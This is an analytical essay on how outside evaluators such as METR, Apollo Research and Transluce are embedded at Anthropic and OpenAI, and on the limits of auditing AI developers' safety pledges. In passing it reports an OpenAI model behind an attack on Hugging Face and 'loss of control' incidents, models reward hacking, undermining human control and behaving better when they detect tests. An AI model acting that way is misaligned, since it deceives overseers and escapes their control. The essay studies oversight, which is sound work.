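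Most public evidence about how a developer uses its own models internally comes from the developer. OpenAI says it learned from the failures of a model that could work alone for long periods, added tests and closer monitoring, and only then restored limited access. The account is informative, but OpenAI decided what to include. In November 2026 California sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A state can use a lawsuit to demand the records behind that figure, which a company can't do just by signing the same pledge as OpenAI.

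The pace of training is the hardest of the five to check, since a developer could delay its releases to honour a pledge while training its next model as fast as ever. Evaluators have seen some of the relevant evidence, but a rival would have seen only the published documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers supplied their most capable internal models and information about how fast they were progressing. METR wrote each developer a private report, and each developer approved what METR could disclose. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's claims about AI that does AI research, the company supplied five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

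### Checking chips or asking people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check AI development under treaties between governments without exposing secrets. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The chip features and devices might eventually confirm how much computing power a company used for training without revealing what it trained. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this equipment, so for now developers have to rely mostly on people.

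Auditors can check some commitments that outsiders cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A competitor worried about cheating needs assurance near the top of this scale, because a company that breaks a pledge will usually try to hide it.

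Auditors can't check some AI companies' commitments from outside the company. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. An evaluator may need to know whether monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to an alarm.

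### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic acted on its September promise to embed evaluators. CNA reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

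METR can publish findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, and Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information from its reports. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

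Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access than METR but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after that review.

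Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. NPR points out that Accenture separately promotes Anthropic's products to companies as part of a business relationship, and that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. An evaluator whose parent company earns money from selling Claude has a reason to avoid findings that would put customers off.

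METR's team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. INPO also sends a larger team to a single nuclear site, but that team leaves after a short visit. METR's staff stay inside the company and can return to a question.

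### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff while it was still negotiating with evaluators. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

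The former employees say the reasons they heard for their firing were pretexts. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says she had been given the access for work and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

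OpenAI says an investigation found that all three fired safety researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a company statement that the breach went beyond what their public letter described and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

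The dispute could weaken outside checks even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Evaluators rely on employees to explain records and point out problems. If employees suspect that three colleagues lost their jobs for talking to METR, they may keep quiet. The three wrote that their dismissals were already having this effect.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to stop working with METR or to give all outside evaluators much narrower access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but the main complaint about the agreements it announced the following month was how narrow the new access was.

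### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table compares the terms of these agreements, and METR's terms at Anthropic, with the conditions that more than 100 researchers and practitioners had proposed in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). A dash marks a term that the news accounts leave out.

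| | Access | Duration | Publication | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forum's minimum conditions** | Equal to that of highly privileged employees, with private conversations with staff | No minimum | Evaluator controls the report; only time-limited redactions to protect a few critical interests | No payment that depends on findings; no other significant business with the company; secure funding after bad findings |
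| **METR at Anthropic** | Six staff, with access similar to internal risk teams | – | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | METR says it takes no payment beyond free model access and computing |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Six staff; agreed models, data and code; employees whom OpenAI approves | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | – |
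| **Transluce at OpenAI** | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and records | Six weeks from early December | Transluce controls the report, but can't publish results on internal-only models | No payment; OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and workspace |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | – | As at Anthropic |
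| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Inner workings of models during training | – | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings to be public | – |

The terms give each assessor access to information that outsiders seldom see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will read raw reasoning text and many transcripts from past training and test runs. They want to learn how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Apollo will investigate whether training rewarded models for undermining human control, and whether models tried to do so during internal use. METR will search the largest training run for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it sets its own priorities within that run.

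Even so, the access is narrower than Altman promised in September. Transluce itself calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

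Apollo also has difficulty publishing what it learns from conversations, because it must either establish each point independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing but not what it was.

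OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. It also presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, which is less demanding than what Altman asked for. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord but not the September promise, and he welcomes it anyway because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

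METR's arrangement at Anthropic meets the Forum's condition on access much better than OpenAI's does. OpenAI does better on the condition that companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree. Goodfire meets the conditions least well. It serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. He thinks its role looks like contract work. Goodfire may still make the models safer, but a rival would have less reason to treat its findings as an independent check.

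By the end of November, OpenAI had therefore matched Anthropic's promise in name but only partly in substance. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot. If that assessment brings access closer to what an employee has, the current terms will look like a cautious start.

### The other large developers

Google, Meta and xAI promised outside evaluation in less specific terms when they signed the White House Accord. They could keep that promise with an arrangement like Anthropic's, one like OpenAI's, or one narrower than either.

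Microsoft didn't sign the Accord, but the Forum's letter includes a post by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, along with posts by Musk and by Hassabis of Google DeepMind, among the calls for embedded evaluators that encouraged the signatories. The testing agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have with the US government can help find dangerous abilities in a model, but they don't by themselves put anyone inside the company to see how staff use it.

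### Limits of auditing

Embedded evaluators depend on the companies they assess. Each company chooses which evaluators to admit, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Some people on one of its projects also had close personal relationships with the companies' staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, says that such ties are hard to avoid because few people have the necessary expertise.

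Evaluators can reduce this dependence by publishing the terms they work under. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so OpenAI would lose some of the credit it hopes to gain if it refused. Outside funding also helps. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing a company's goodwill wouldn't bankrupt it, though it would still lose access. Only a law can take the decision about access away from the company, which is why Kokotajlo wants one, and Amodei lists embedded evaluators among five elements of the legislation he proposed in November.

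Test results also may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results often reveal little beyond the setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents. Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

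Access inside the company partly answers this objection, because an evaluator who can read records of what models did during ordinary work doesn't have to rely on artificial scenarios. Apollo asks about internal use for this reason. Mallen also thinks existing evidence is fairly strong that current models aren't cheating on tasks to pursue some long-term goal. But neither that evidence nor the records can show how a more capable successor will behave.

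Trade secrets are the hardest limit to remove, because commercially valuable information can also be important for judging a risk. A training method may explain both why a model is better than its rivals and why it deceives its users. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property or security, or because supplying it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Companies also have reason to worry about leaks from evaluators. METR reported that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

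Outside evaluators can examine confidential material without publishing it. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on evidence that the public never sees. With both methods, readers must trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is independent and has seen enough to judge.

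An evaluator may also see too little because the company chooses what to hand over. For an earlier review in 2025, Anthropic supplied METR with internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR could check these against one another, but a company that wanted to hide something could have left it out of all three. Employee-like access makes hiding things much harder because evaluators can look for themselves and ask people whom management didn't choose.

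Even accurate findings may change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence the company's decisions. INPO's inspectors could count on an insurer and a regulator to act on their findings. Evaluators at AI companies can publish a criticism or take it to the board, but they can't make the company stop what they criticize.

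### Assurance for the public or for rivals

So far, embedded evaluators mainly inform the public, the company's board and its own researchers. Competitors can read the evaluators' reports too, but a firm that has made a conditional pledge needs to know whether a particular competitor is currently keeping its promise. A report on whether OpenAI's tests detect deception would not show whether the company was keeping a pledge about the pace of training.

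A clean report should reassure a rival more if the evaluator rarely misses cheating. Suppose A thinks B is 60% likely to comply, but needs that to be 83%, as in the example with strong rivalry. An evaluator passes every firm that complies, but also 40% of those that cheat. After a clean report, A should think B is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or about 79%, likely to comply, which is still too low for A to sign. If the evaluator passed only 20% of firms that cheat, the figure would be 88%, and A would sign if it was equally confident about the others.

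Under OpenAI's current terms, a breach could go unnoticed in many places. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models a worried competitor knows least about. METR's first assessment covers one training run, so a company with similar terms could keep its promise in that run and break it in another. Rivals also learn little from a six-week visit about what a company does afterward.

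METR's position at Anthropic comes closer to what a pledge needs, because its staff can look across the company and publish without permission. If METR reported that Anthropic had broken a promise, OpenAI could read the report like anyone else. But METR can't examine architecture, and its task is to assess risks and practices. It hasn't committed to certifying to competitors that Anthropic is training at an agreed pace.

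Reports like these could still help with conditional promises companies have already made, such as Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards. METR's findings about OpenAI's largest training run would be better evidence than OpenAI's own account. Because METR works inside both companies, it could also judge them by the same standard if both give it comparable access.

A joint slowdown would require every member to give evaluators the right to examine any training run. On a fixed schedule, the evaluators would have to determine whether each company had stayed within the limit. They could report only that finding, without telling competitors what the company was building or when it planned to release it. No evaluator has this job under any of the arrangements in the table.
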